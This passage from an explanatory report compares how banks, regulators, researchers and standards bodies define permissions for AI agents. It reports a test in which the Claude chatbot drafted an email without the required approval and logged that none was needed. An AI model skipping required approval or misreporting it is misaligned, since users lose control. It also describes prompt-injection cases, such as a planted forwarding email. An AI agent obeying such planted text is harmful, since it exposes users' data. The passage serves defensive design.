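
Visa and Mastercard are also working with the payments company Ant International to make their agent protocols compatible (McConvey, 2026, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*). Otherwise, a merchant might have to support a different way of describing the same spending limit for each network.

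### Adoption so far

People already use agents to shop. *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026) cites Meta's statements that 10 million people in the United States downloaded its Muse agent in 40 days, that shopping was its most common use, and that purchases averaged over $200. It also notes that Visa announced live agent transactions in July 2026. These figures don't show how many purchases used signed mandates, which an agent doesn't need to shop with an ordinary card.

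The specifications are still at an early stage. AP2 is at version 0.2, and in April 2026 Verifiable Intent was a version 0.1 draft with 21 open issues on its public code page. The World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) cites analysts' estimates that agents could handle $3 trillion to $5 trillion in transactions by 2030, but doesn't specify whether this is an annual or cumulative figure. Its author is the chief executive of the FIDO Alliance, which has an interest in persuading companies that they will need its standards.

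## Open banking, where regulators commission the list of permissions

The payment schemes for AI agents are voluntary, and the companies behind them choose which limits to offer. In the United Kingdom, the competition regulator ordered the largest banks to adopt one list of permissions for account data and pay for writing it. Australia went further and had a public body write its list. The United States set conditions for a private body to meet.

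Open banking lets people share their bank data with outside companies or have those companies make payments for them. Many apps previously relied on screen scraping, in which the customer gives the app their bank password and the app logs in and copies their data.

### One list for nine British banks

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded in 2016 that large, established banks did not have to compete hard enough for customers. Its February 2017 order gave the nine largest banks a year to open their data, as Finextra's *CMA issues final order on Open Banking* (2017) reported. According to the CMA's *Roadmap Completion Decision*, the banks had to create and fund a body, Open Banking Limited, to agree on common standards, consult on them and publish them for free.

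An app asks a bank for data by registering a consent. The consent lists the permissions, when they expire and how far back the transactions may go, as Open Banking Limited's *Account and Transaction API Profile* explains. The customer then approves the request at the bank, in a process based on OAuth. Open Banking Limited's *Permissions & Data Clusters for AIS journeys* (2026) sets the words that the customer sees:

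| Permission code | Heading | Wording under the heading | Data the app receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ReadAccountsBasic` | Your Account Details | Any other name by which you refer to this account | currency and nickname |
| `ReadBalances` | Your Account Details | Your account balance | balance and credit line |
| `ReadDirectDebits` | Your Regular Payments | Your Direct Debits | names, status and previous payments |
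| `ReadTransactionsBasic` with `ReadTransactionsCredits` | Your Account Transactions | Your incoming transactions | amounts, dates and references, but not who paid |
| `ReadTransactionsDetail` with `ReadTransactionsCredits` | Your Account Transactions | Details of your incoming transactions | the same, plus who paid |

The transaction permissions come in pairs because one code sets the level of detail and the other sets the direction of the payments. A bank rejects a request that has only one of the two.

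Suppose the owner of the small firm wants an agent to check which customers have paid their invoices. The pair in the last row shows the agent the payers' names but no outgoing payments, so the payroll stays private. The agent still sees every other incoming payment, such as a tax refund or a loan, because the list has no category for particular payers. The list also has no field for purpose.

Both the app and the bank must show the headings and let the customer open them to see the individual permissions. Open Banking Limited reports that the headings helped customers in its research understand what they were sharing, but doesn't give the number of people tested. However, the headings hide some important differences. An app that requests incoming payments without names and one that requests every payment with names both show "Your Account Transactions", so a customer has to open the heading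 to tell them apart.

### Who ran the British scheme

The nine banks paid for the standards, but an independent trustee made the decisions, with advice from a steering group that included banks, newer financial companies and customer representatives. The CMA approved the trustee's timetable, sometimes after changing it.

This arrangement gave the trustee a lot of power and left it unclear who supervised the trustee. An independent report in 2021 found that the trustee had not made sure the body was properly managed. The CMA's *Lessons Learned Review* quotes the report's conclusion that governance "clearly fell down the cracks between the CMA and the CMA9", meaning the nine banks. The report also found the CMA partly at fault.

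Writing the standards took much less time than getting every bank to implement the full program. Open Banking Limited's *Account and Transaction API Specification* came out in June 2017, less than five months after the order. A CMA consultation response updated in March 2022 still described completion as due by the end of 2021. According to the CMA, seven banks had finished by October 2023, and Allied Irish Bank and Bank of Ireland finished later. Some of the delay came from features added to the program.

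One of those features led to a dispute about a category. In July 2021 the CMA required the nine banks to support "sweeping", in which an app automatically moves money between a customer's own accounts, for example from a current account to savings. The banks had to offer this for free but could negotiate terms for other recurring payments, so a broader definition of sweeping would help apps at the banks' expense. The CMA's *Retail banking market investigation* records later questions about whether certain uses counted as sweeping, which the CMA was still dealing with in March 2022.

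### Australia's public standards body

Australia's Consumer Data Right (CDR) gives people a legal right to share data that certain businesses hold about them. It began with the four largest banks in July 2020 and later expanded to energy companies. Taxpayers fund the Data Standards Body, which writes the permissions and the wording consumers see, while banks pay for their own systems.

A chair appointed by the government makes the standards without a vote, after consulting an advisory committee that includes industry and consumer representatives. The chair must normally also publish a draft for at least 28 days of public comment.

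| Permission code | Heading shown to consumers | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| `bank:accounts.basic:read` | Account name, type and balance | basic account information |
| `bank:accounts.detail:read` | Account numbers and features | account numbers, interest rates, fees and discounts |
| `bank:transactions:read` | Transaction details | incoming and outgoing payments, with names |
| `bank:payees:read` | Saved payees | names and account details the customer has saved |

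These categories are broader than the British ones. An app can't get an account's name without also getting permission to see its balance, and the firm's invoice-checking agent would see the payroll because one permission covers both incoming and outgoing payments. However, the CDR rules limit companies to the data they reasonably need to provide their service. This protects people from some unnecessary requests, but a bank that receives `bank:transactions:read` can't tell whether the agent needs outgoing payments.

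The standards body has tested prototype consent screens with members of the public since 2019. Under the early rules, people had to make many separate choices, and apps could not preselect options. After a review that drew on this research, the government changed the rules in November 2024. An app can now combine several consents in one step and preselect the data its service needs. Fewer steps should make the process less tiring, but people may pay less attention to what they are sharing.

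In Australia, the competition regulator or a company harmed by a violation can ask a court to enforce the standards. In 2025 National Australia Bank paid penalties of A$751,200 over allegations that it had failed to provide accurate credit limits in response to four data requests. A customer whose credit limit is reported incorrectly might be refused a loan, so a shared category is of little use if the data in it is unreliable.

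### The American test for a private standards body

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) left the categories to industry. Its legal basis is section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which gives consumers a right to their financial data in electronic form. The CFPB's *Required Rulemaking on Personal Financial Data Rights* (2024) reasoned that very detailed federal requirements could quickly become obsolete, and that private bodies could keep up better if their processes were fair. It set five criteria for recognizing one:

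| Criterion | What the standards body must show |
|---|---|
| Openness | interested parties, including consumer groups and companies that receive data, can take a meaningful part |
| Balance | no single interest dominates decisions, and small companies have a real voice |
| Due process and appeals | it has public procedures and handles procedural appeals impartially |
| Consensus | standards have general agreement, though not necessarily everyone's |
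| Transparency | its procedures are open to participants and the public |

These criteria addressed several weaknesses that commenters on the proposal had raised. One commenter warned that banks had gained too much influence over another country's standards body because it excluded financial technology companies. Consumer advocates pointed out that some existing bodies gave different categories of members different voting rights. The CFPB responded by naming data recipients as an interested party and requiring balance on committees as well as boards.

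The CFPB rejected requests for a veto. A trade group for companies that use bank data wanted a standard to fail if every such company, or every data provider, opposed it. A data provider argued that data providers should have to agree to a standard because most of the proposed obligations fell on them. The CFPB replied that favoring one group would give that group "unwarranted influence". Some companies also disputed whether the bureau had legal authority to recognize standards bodies.

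### How the Financial Data Exchange votes

Banks, financial technology companies and data aggregators (firms that connect apps to many banks) started the Financial Data Exchange (FDX) in 2017. FDX applied for recognition in September 2024. Digital Transactions notes that a Canadian organization, the Digital Governance Standards Institute, also applied. The American Bankers Association supported FDX, pointing out that the FDX format already connected over 94 million consumer accounts.

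The CFPB approved FDX on January 8, 2025, for five years. Under the CFPB's *Decision and Order* (2025), the FDX board has up to 12 directors from data providers such as banks, up to 12 from companies that use the data, and two from noncommercial groups, which can include consumer organizations. Adopting a standard takes two-thirds of the votes at a meeting.

With all 26 directors present, a standard needs 18 votes, so nine directors can block it. Data providers can therefore block a standard if nine of their directors vote together, and so can the companies that use the data. The noncommercial directors can't block one by themselves.

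Attendance can change the balance of votes. The CFPB's conditions require a majority of directors to be present, including at least three from each commercial side. At a meeting of 14 directors, 11 from one side could pass a standard without any votes from the other side's three. The conditions also allow a vote with neither noncommercial director present. The CFPB said it would consider further requirements if consumers' interests didn't get enough attention.

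FDX's members pay for its work through dues. The CFPB required FDX to check that the dues don't distort participation, and to adopt a policy against members influencing standards through extra payments. Nonmembers must be able to use the recognized standards for free, on the same terms as members.

The CFPB's recognition of FDX doesn't depend on what the standards contain. A consumer group could join FDX and object that a data category is too broad, but the recognition criteria guarantee it only an appeal about procedure. The CFPB can revoke recognition if FDX stops following a fair process, but that is a poor remedy for one badly drawn category.

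### A rule under reconsideration

A Kentucky bank and two banking trade groups sued over the wider data rights rule on the day the CFPB issued it in October 2024. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *The Future of the CFPB Open Banking Rule Remains Open* (2025) quotes their claim that American open banking was "already flourishing" through private arrangements. In February 2025, under the new Trump administration, the CFPB joined the plaintiffs in asking the court to pause the case.

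That October, the court barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule until the agency finished reconsidering it, as PYMNTS's *Court Halts CFPB’s Open Banking Rule as Banks, FinTechs Await Rewrite* reports. The bureau sent a revised proposal to the White House for review in August 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026) noted that the proposal's contents were not yet public. A few days later, PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026) reported that the bureau was moving to lift the ban on charging outside companies for access to consumers' data.

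Fees could limit access even if the categories stay the same. A budgeting app with permission to read transactions may not fetch them every day if each request costs money. Fees would especially affect an agent that checks accounts often.

### Does a public mandate work better?

A public mandate can require companies to take part even when they would rather not. Banks have a commercial reason to make it hard for customers to take their data to a competitor, and voluntary talks can collapse when one side is happy with the status quo, as advertising companies were in the Do Not Track talks. A single compulsory list also saves app developers from learning a separate set of permissions for every bank.

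The Consumer Federation of America (2025) argues that the American market needs both strong rules and an industry standards body. Without shared standards, it says, a small group of aggregators has often requested data far more frequently than consumers expect. The cost of building proper connections has also discouraged many banks from abandoning screen scraping. A free list of permissions may therefore not be enough, because each bank still has to pay to implement it.

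Uptake varies so much among the three countries that it can't settle the question:

- **United Kingdom:** more than six million people used open banking services by June 2022, over 10% of consumers who were online. Open Banking Limited counted more than 15 million users by mid-2025.
- **Australia:** a review for the Australian Banking Association found that only 0.31% of bank customers had an active data-sharing arrangement at the end of 2023.
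- **United States:** FDX's format connected over 94 million accounts before any federal mandate took effect, according to the American Bankers Association.

The American figure is for accounts, and one person can have several. It still supports the banks' argument that a market can grow without a mandate, though the prospect of regulation may have encouraged companies to cooperate. The Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's *Open Banking* says a lack of standardization continues to hold back wider use in the United States.

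Australia is the strongest evidence against a detailed mandate. The government had legal force, consumer testing and a common vocabulary, but these did not create much demand. The same review estimated that banks had spent about A$1.5 billion on the CDR, though the banks' association had an interest in emphasizing the cost. The review doesn't show that the categories caused the low uptake, and Australians could still use apps that relied on screen scraping.

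Regulators also depend on the companies they regulate for technical knowledge. In Britain, nine banks funded the standards body, and the CFPB chose an industry organization partly because it doubted that federal rules could keep up. Public comment periods help outsiders take part, but a small consumer group has fewer people than a large bank to read a technical draft.

The British experience makes a good case for forcing banks to share data in a common format. It gives less support to having officials write each category, because a body funded by the banks did much of that work. The American experience shows that public backing can be unstable. FDX's recognition runs until 2030, but the rule that would have given its standards much of their legal significance was being redrafted within a year of publication.

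### Where AI agents fit

The British list from March 2026 has no separate permission for AI agents. A company that offers an agent can use the same permissions as any other authorized app, and the standard wording doesn't tell customers that software may choose what to do with the data. British recurring payments can have limits on each payment and on the total for a period, which would suit an agent. But the CMA's requirement covers only transfers between a customer's own accounts, so an agent can't rely on it to buy groceries.

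Australia's banking permissions also cover reading data. A law passed in 2024 allows the Consumer Data Right (CDR) to expand to actions such as making payments or switching providers, but the government has to approve each type of action first. That approval would be a natural point to decide whether an agent needs different permissions from a person using an app.

American law does not clearly separate reading from acting. The 2024 rule required banks to share information that authorized companies could use to initiate payments, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Open Banking Regulation in 2026* (2026). An agent permitted only to read that information might therefore gain some of what it needs to move money.

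Dodd-Frank's definition of a consumer includes an "agent, trustee, or representative" acting for an individual, but Congress wrote it in 2010 with people and organizations in mind. PYMNTS's *CFPB Presses to Rewrite Open Banking Rule* reports that the CFPB has asked who should count as a representative. The answer could determine whether a company whose AI agent acts for a customer has a right to that customer's data or has to negotiate with each bank for access.

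## Permissions worked out from each task, without a fixed list

Regulators and banks took years to adopt a common list of bank permissions. A language model can write a permission for a single task in seconds, and some researchers think this makes an agreed list unnecessary. The owner of the small firm would write "send last quarter's invoices to our accountant and nobody else", and software would enforce that instruction.

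*Beyond OAuth* argues that even finer scopes cannot express a limit that comes from the task itself, such as the amount on an invoice held by another service. Its system, PAuth, derives permissions from the task's wording. In tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, and on a separate working agent, PAuth allowed every legitimate task and blocked every hostile call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a task's wording can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt can request more than the user intended.

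### Conseca writes a policy for each request

Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, describe Conseca, a system from Google that works as follows:

1. The user gives the agent a task.
2. A language model receives the task, the documentation for the agent's tools and some "trusted context", such as the user's name and known email addresses. It doesn't see the text of emails or files, which could contain an attacker's instructions.
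3. The model writes a rule for each tool operation. The rule states whether the agent may use the operation, which inputs are acceptable, and why.
4. The agent proposes an action, and ordinary code checks it against the policy.
5. If the action fails the check, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

In one example, Alice asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The resulting policy forbids deletion and lets the agent write to work.com addresses only if the subject line contains "urgent", so it would block a reply with the subject "Server down". The policy's stated reason limits recipients to a list of work users, but the rule accepts any work.com address. Tsai and Bagdasarian leave it to experts to check that the reasons and rules match.

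Three parties set categories here. The tool's maker defined sending and deleting as separate operations, and the agent's developer chose the trusted context and wrote sample policies for the model to imitate. The model then determined what counts as urgent.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on a simulated office computer. They ran 20 tasks, such as backing up important files by email, five times each.

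| Policy | Average tasks completed, out of 20 | Blocked inappropriate actions? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | no |
| Fixed: anything except deletion | 12.2 | no |
| Fixed: no changes at all | 0.0 | yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | yes |

The last column is based largely on one planted email, which told the agent to forward messages about security problems to an employee. Conseca blocked the forwarding unless the user had asked the agent to carry out tasks in urgent emails. An inside/outside rule would have missed this attack, because the employee had a company address. But the two fixed policies were very crude, so Conseca might have had less of an advantage over a carefully written list.

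### AC4A translates sentences into an application's categories

Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, let users write permissions in ordinary words, but each application supplies the categories behind them. A calendar's developer might arrange events by year, month and day, and define the actions "read", "write" and "create". A permission then works like this:

1. The user types "Grant access to calendar for July 2026 to see my schedule".
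2. A model translates this into permission to read July 2026, which the user can edit before approving.
3. When the agent calls the calendar, a function written by the calendar's developer works out what permissions the call needs.
4. A second function from the same developer subtracts what the user has granted. The call goes ahead only if nothing is left.

On websites, AC4A hides the parts of a page that the agent has no permission to see. Outsiders can write the categories for a site. Sharma and Grossman did this for Outlook Calendar without Microsoft's help, but their categories could stop working if Microsoft redesigns the page. Any part of a page that nobody has categorized stays visible to the agent.

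The developer's categories limit which of a user's rules AC4A can enforce. A user can write "check out only if the total is under $200", but AC4A can't enforce it unless the developer has made a separate category for checkouts under $200. The developer can also put an operation in the wrong category. Sharma and Grossman's sample calendar function checks for words such as "create" or "edit" in an operation's name and treats everything else as reading, so an operation named `delete_event` would count as a read. The function is only an illustration, but AC4A relies on such functions and has no independent check for this kind of mistake.

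Sharma and Grossman evaluated AC4A with two demonstrations and no benchmark. In the first, an agent could view or delete the history of a tic-tac-toe game only with the right permission. In the second, an agent booked a flight using Outlook Calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. With permission to read the June 2026 calendar, it couldn't see July or add an event on June 29. It could search for flights, but needed the user's separate approval to book one and to read the credit card.

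The researchers triggered the forbidden requests themselves and created the permissions by hand. The demonstrations show that AC4A enforces the permissions it receives, but they don't measure how often the model correctly translates a user's sentence into permissions.

### MiniScope picks from existing scopes

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to plan the task but not to choose the permissions. It reads each provider's documentation to find which OAuth scopes allow which operations. The agent submits a plan, and a solver finds the least permissive set of scopes that covers it. The user can allow any new scope once, for the session or always, or refuse it. MiniScope keeps the user's credentials away from the agent and checks every call.

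For each scope s, c(s) is the number of operations it allows, and x(s) is 1 if the solver selects s and 0 otherwise. The solver minimizes the sum of c(s)·x(s) while ensuring that every operation in the plan has at least one selected scope that allows it.

This sum counts an operation twice if two chosen scopes both allow it. Suppose a plan could run with either two scopes that allow ten operations each, nine of them shared, or a single scope that allows 15. The two scopes together allow only 11 operations, but their sum is 20, so the solver would choose the single scope. Developers can replace the sum with another measure, but someone has to choose it. Xu notes that the MiniScope paper doesn't discuss whether a task has only one smallest set of permissions.

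MiniScope uses the providers' own categories, so it can't limit Gmail's sending permission to emails addressed to the firm's accountant. The permissions it selects also depend on the agent's plan, since different ways of reaching the same goal can require different permissions, as Zhou and Zhang point out. If the agent plans to delete a file unnecessarily, MiniScope finds the smallest permission that includes deletion.

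Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on model-written requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. As a baseline, they asked five language models to choose the scopes. Three commercial models from 2025 matched MiniScope's answer 70% to 83% of the time, and two open models matched it 20% to 34% of the time. Because MiniScope's answer was the standard, this comparison can't show whether its measure of cost is right.

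MiniScope added only 1% to 6% to the running time. Having GPT-5 choose the scopes added about six cents to a request involving several applications. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope interrupted the user on 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was.

The solver also found excess permissions in six connectors, the built-in links between a chatbot and another service. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permissions covering 50 operations when a set covering 32 was enough. The extra operations included changing and deleting emails, although ChatGPT presented the connector as read-only.

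*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026), a newer proposal for companies, also starts from a list. A model would read each task and grant only the permissions that task needs, choosing from 15 that Noyan wrote, such as `email_send_external`. Noyan has published 600 invented tasks with model-written labels and checked the labels on 60 of them against expert review. Agreement was high, at 0.917, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Noyan has not yet evaluated the model that would grant permissions to a working agent.

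### A survey of 21 proposals

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 systems that let individual users have their own permissions. Twelve were preprints, eight were peer-reviewed publications and one was open-source software without a paper. They classified each system by what the user provides, how this becomes a policy, and what checks the agent's actions:

| Stage | Approaches and number of systems |
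|---|---|
| Specification | ordinary language (6); no user input (5); choices from a menu (5); security labels (3); structured rules (2); any code the user writes (1) |
| Derivation | the system uses the user's policy exactly (9); a model predicts the policy from the task or other context (7); a model translates the user's policy (4); ordinary code translates it (2); no translation (1) |
| Enforcement | ordinary code (12); a model judges compliance (3); a model writes new checks for each request (3); the user decides (3); a model writes the checks once, from the policy (1); outside tools (1); the agent's own compliance (1) |

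A system can appear under several approaches. AC4A, for example, accepts both ordinary language and menu choices.

Michael and Roesner looked for three qualities:

- **Low user effort:** 12 systems spare users from specifying detailed policies.
- **Formal specification:** 11 express policies with mathematical or logical precision.
- **Deterministic enforcement:** 12 have checks that don't depend on a model's judgment.

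They conclude that none of the 21 systems fully combines low effort, a formal specification and deterministic checks. Conseca requires little effort and has deterministic checks, but it has no formal specification. MiniScope has a formal specification and deterministic checks, but they don't count it as low-effort. They think AC4A comes close, but its resource types lack a formal definition. They also don't count its enforcement as deterministic, because an application's functions could call a model.

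However, Michael and Roesner's lists place one system, FORGE, under all three headings. FORGE uses a model to turn policies in ordinary language into logical rules, which ordinary code then checks. The survey doesn't explain why FORGE falls short. FORGE is a revision of another system in the survey, so Michael and Roesner may have added it late without updating the conclusion.

Either way, the three qualities don't guarantee a good policy. If a model misreads "our accountant" as anyone in the accounting department, a formal rule with deterministic checks will enforce that mistake every time. Users would then need a way to correct the policy, but only six of the 21 systems clearly let them change or revoke a permission.

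### Five commercial agents

Michael and Roesner also tested five products in late May and early June 2026. They connected the chatbots to a Gmail account made for the study, gave the desktop agents a folder, and tried the available settings.

| Agent | How users control it | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | sometimes skipped approval when the setting required it |
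| Claude Cowork | approves access to folders | users couldn't revoke access within the app |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | approves each action that needs permission | no way to approve in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | no permission settings for its remote browser | could reach Gmail without the approval that chat mode required |
| Codex | approves actions, or turns on review by a model | model review applied to every tool in the session |

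The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though the setting for drafts was "Needs approval". Its log recorded that the action needed no approval, and when asked why, the chatbot replied that it had inferred permission from the prompt. The setting doesn't work as labeled, and the only way to stop the behavior was to block the tool. Most users may still want this behavior, since someone who asks for a draft presumably wants one.

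Michael and Roesner reproduced the Claude result at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on July 2. Their other observations date from the original tests, and they caution that commercial agents change quickly. Anthropic has expanded automatic review in Claude Code, a coding agent that was not one of the five tested. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan now start in "auto mode", in which a model checks whether each action can go ahead. In earlier versions, only some plans started in this mode.

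### How consistently models classify actions

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested a model that sorts tools by consequence, such as spending money, sending information or deleting something. A user could then forbid deletion once, and the rule would apply to any tool.

Yan had the model classify ten clear tools and ten difficult ones, ten times each. The clear tools got the same labels every time, but five of the difficult ones got different action labels across runs. A user's rule against deletion might therefore block such a tool one day but not another, unless the system saves the first label.

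Three people had also labeled 120 tools by hand. On the 100 that Yan hadn't used to refine the instructions, the model's labels matched theirs for a tool's main action 90% of the time, and for its full set of actions 69% of the time. Yan simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. Using the model's labels, the rules let through 14% of the tools they should have stopped, and blocked 4% of those they should have allowed. Yan deliberately chose many difficult tools, so the error rate for everyday tools is probably lower. But the tests didn't include misleading descriptions, which a malicious tool maker might write.

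The model still did better than simpler methods. Its labels fully matched the human ones on 72.5% of all 120 tools, compared with 43.3% for keyword matching and 16.7% for broad categories like those OAuth scopes often use.

Stricter automatic review can also block useful work. *Parallax* (2026) reports that its safety system blocked none of 50 legitimate actions at the default setting but 18 at the strictest. A classifier trained to spot attacks in text, not to judge agents' actions, caused 14 of those errors. A language model caused the other four, which the paper attributes to the model's verdicts varying between runs.

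### Rules and the decisions that follow

Yan also studied whether people's own rules gave them better control. In the study, 113 participants who didn't work in software each supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task.

| Who made the decisions | Participants | Share of the excess actions blocked |
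|---|---|---|
| The participant approved every action | 34 | 59.6% |
| A model allowed some actions and asked about the rest | 44 | 53.9% |
| The participant set rules in advance | 35 | 39.6% |

Participants who set rules chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Yan had assigned every action to its category in advance, so the software followed the rules exactly. The rules gave weak protection because 114 of the 140 were set to "ask", and participants then approved two-thirds of the excess actions they saw.

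Many of these approvals went against what people had said they wanted. Before the simulation, participants had judged examples of the actions. In 56 cases, someone had said the agent should never take an action but later set its category to "ask". Participants approved 24 of those actions when the agent tried them.

The categories were part of the problem. "Never" rules blocked 31 excess actions but also 11 that the task required, because one rule covered very different purchases or messages. Reading private information was an exception, since every such action in the simulation was excessive. A "never" rule there would have blocked nothing the task required, but 23 of 35 people still chose "ask". They didn't know which actions were coming, and they weren't risking real money or privacy in the simulation.

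Software could instead predict what each person would decide. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a model that predicted users' data-sharing decisions with 85.1% accuracy. Without a user's past decisions, accuracy fell to 66.9%, so the model would be wrong about a new user roughly one time in three.

### An unseen category setter

The most serious objection to these systems is that they hide who sets the categories. When a model classifies an email as urgent or an action as destructive, the boundary depends on how the model's developer trained and instructed it. Users can't look up that boundary or ask a committee to change it, and it may change without notice when the model is updated.

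Claude Code's auto mode, for example, blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the environment the user has declared, according to *Ajar* (2026), a study of defenses for agents. These categories are broad, and Anthropic decides how to apply them. Anthropic hasn't released the classifier's source, so the researchers had to test it by having the agent propose calls and recording the verdicts. Ordinary users are unlikely to do that before trusting an agent with their files.

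Supporters of generated policies reply that fixed lists leave out the context that makes an action acceptable. Tsai and Bagdasarian point out that whether it is right to delete an email depends on its content, the user's goal and whether the account is for work. Nobody can write a rule for every combination in advance, so a fixed list will forbid some useful actions and permit some harmful ones.

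The reply is convincing about context, but it doesn't address the complaint about secrecy. Conseca partly addresses it, because its policies are readable and developers can save them or show them to users. But each policy shows only how the model interpreted one task, so an owner who gives an agent 40 tasks a day would have 40 policies to check.

*Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) proposes writing context-dependent policies while an application is in development. Developers can review and correct the policies before any agent runs, and a separate service then enforces them. This makes the boundaries easier for developers to inspect, but it again leaves them with a set of rules to maintain.

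Appeals are harder to provide. A user could override a blocked action they disagree with, although Conseca's prototype doesn't offer this, but the override wouldn't change how the model draws the boundary next time. Tsai and Bagdasarian expect developers to keep expert-written rules or user confirmation for high-risk actions, such as unlocking a door, so someone would still have to decide which actions are high-risk.

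## The bodies now writing standards for agent authorization

Even if a model writes the permission for a task, other companies' software has to understand it. The small firm's agent, its mail provider and its accounting service may come from three different suppliers. Four of the bodies working on this problem differ in who runs them and how much they define:

| Body | Who can take part | Who decides | Who pays | What it defines |
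|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth working group at the IETF | anyone, as an individual | chairs judge whether there is rough consensus, and a steering group approves the result | meeting fees, sponsors and the nonprofit Internet Society | message formats |
| AuthZEN group at the OpenID Foundation | anyone who signs an agreement on intellectual property | the group approves drafts, and the Foundation's members vote on final standards | members' dues | message formats |
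| MCP, under the Agentic AI Foundation | anyone can propose a change | MCP's maintainers | dues from member companies | message formats and the meaning of four tool labels |
| Agent identity project at NIST | anyone can comment | NIST staff | taxpayers | guidance on using existing standards |

The FIDO Alliance is doing similar work for payments. MCP's four labels are the only categories for agents' actions that any of the four bodies in the table has adopted. Otherwise, the bodies standardize how software carries a permission and let whoever uses the format name the actions, recipients and purposes.

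### Individual drafts and adopted work at the IETF

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes many of the internet's basic protocols, including OAuth. Anyone can upload a proposal, called an Internet-Draft, which expires after six months unless someone revises or replaces it. A working group can adopt the draft and take control of its text. An adopted draft still has to go through several reviews before it becomes a standard.

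The IETF OAuth group's page, *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth)*, lists any draft whose file name follows the pattern "draft-lastname-oauth", so an individual's draft is easy to mistake for the group's own work. In mid-June 2026 the page listed nine adopted drafts in progress and seven more in the final stages of approval or publication. None of these 16 had "agent" in its title, although some could be useful to agents. The page also listed 46 related documents, nearly all of them individual drafts. Ten of the 46, totaling 346 pages, had "agent" or "agentic" in their titles.

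*Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0* (Cruz, 2026) is the longest of the ten, at 83 pages, and has a single author. It proposes adding structured fields to OAuth tokens for an agent's task, its limits, the chain of delegation and any human oversight it requires. Anyone searching for an OAuth standard for agents could easily find this document and assume that the IETF had endorsed it.

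The group has struggled to keep up with the number of drafts. According to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), George Fletcher, a participant, told a meeting on June 1 that people had submitted 32 drafts about agents and delegation in six months. He had used Claude to find and sort them because there were too many for one person to read. Seven proposed ways to delegate authority, and several authors were using the acronym AIP for different proposals. Fletcher said one draft he had agreed to review "didn't end up saying anything". He also wondered how many drafts described working systems and how many were AI-generated.

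Rifaat Shekh-Yusef, one of the two chairs, said that drafts the group had already adopted would come first. Other drafts would need discussion on the mailing list and people willing to implement and deploy them to get meeting time. This is a sensible way to filter out empty proposals, but it favors participants who run products. A patients' group could explain why agents need a "treatment" category, but it probably couldn't offer to deploy an authorization server.

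Participants also disagreed about how to start. Bjorn Hjelm wanted to agree first on terminology and a problem statement, because people were using different names for the same thing. Pieter Kasselman replied that such exercises tend to go unfinished and unused. Dick Hardt, who edited the 2012 OAuth standard, and Shekh-Yusef had once begun a guide to identity terms. Instead of writing definitions, which Hardt called challenging, they planned to list where existing documents used each word. If specialists find it hard to agree on what "credential" means, a shared definition of "financial record" will probably be even harder to reach.

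Later in 2026 the IETF gave the OAuth group a new charter, set out in its *WG Review Announcement* (2026). The charter extends the group's work to authorizing automated agents, including those that act across several organizations. It doesn't mention a common list of permissions, and none of its three dated milestones is specifically about agents.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how to combine existing standards for agents instead of inventing new ones. By September 2026, WIMSE, an IETF working group on identity for software in large systems, had adopted the draft. It treats an agent as software that needs its own identifier and short-lived credentials. It also forbids giving the language model access to those credentials, so that an attacker can't get the model to reveal them.

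The draft says an identity system should give agents access "at the right time for the right reason". But it covers policy, the rules for what an agent may do, in less than one of its 29 pages, and gives far more space to identifiers, credentials and tokens. A company could follow its identity advice closely and still have to work out what counts as a right reason.

The OAuth group held more online meetings in September and October. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, reports that one covered how software can prove it is the rightful holder of a token. Requiring this proof would stop a thief from using an agent's token, but it wouldn't change what the agent itself can do with the token.

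### What detailed records could reveal

*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, May 2026) proposes linking records of what a user intended, what the user delegated, what a system authorized and what the agent did. Linking these records would make it easier to establish whether the owner, the agent or the mail provider was responsible for a misdirected invoice. In November the IETF held an exploratory session on auditing agents at its San Francisco meeting.

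The same records could also reveal a lot about the user. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, compares knowing that someone visited several airline websites with knowing the instructions they gave an agent. Those instructions might be to find a cheap flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets the traveler to a job interview without their employer finding out. The airline needs only some of this information. Flanagan also warns that if agents carry the same identifier everywhere, different services could link one person's activities.

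More precise categories can reduce excess permissions, but they can also reveal a person's purpose to more companies. A single trusted system could limit this disclosure by checking the purpose and sharing with the other companies only whether the action is allowed.

### One AuthZEN request

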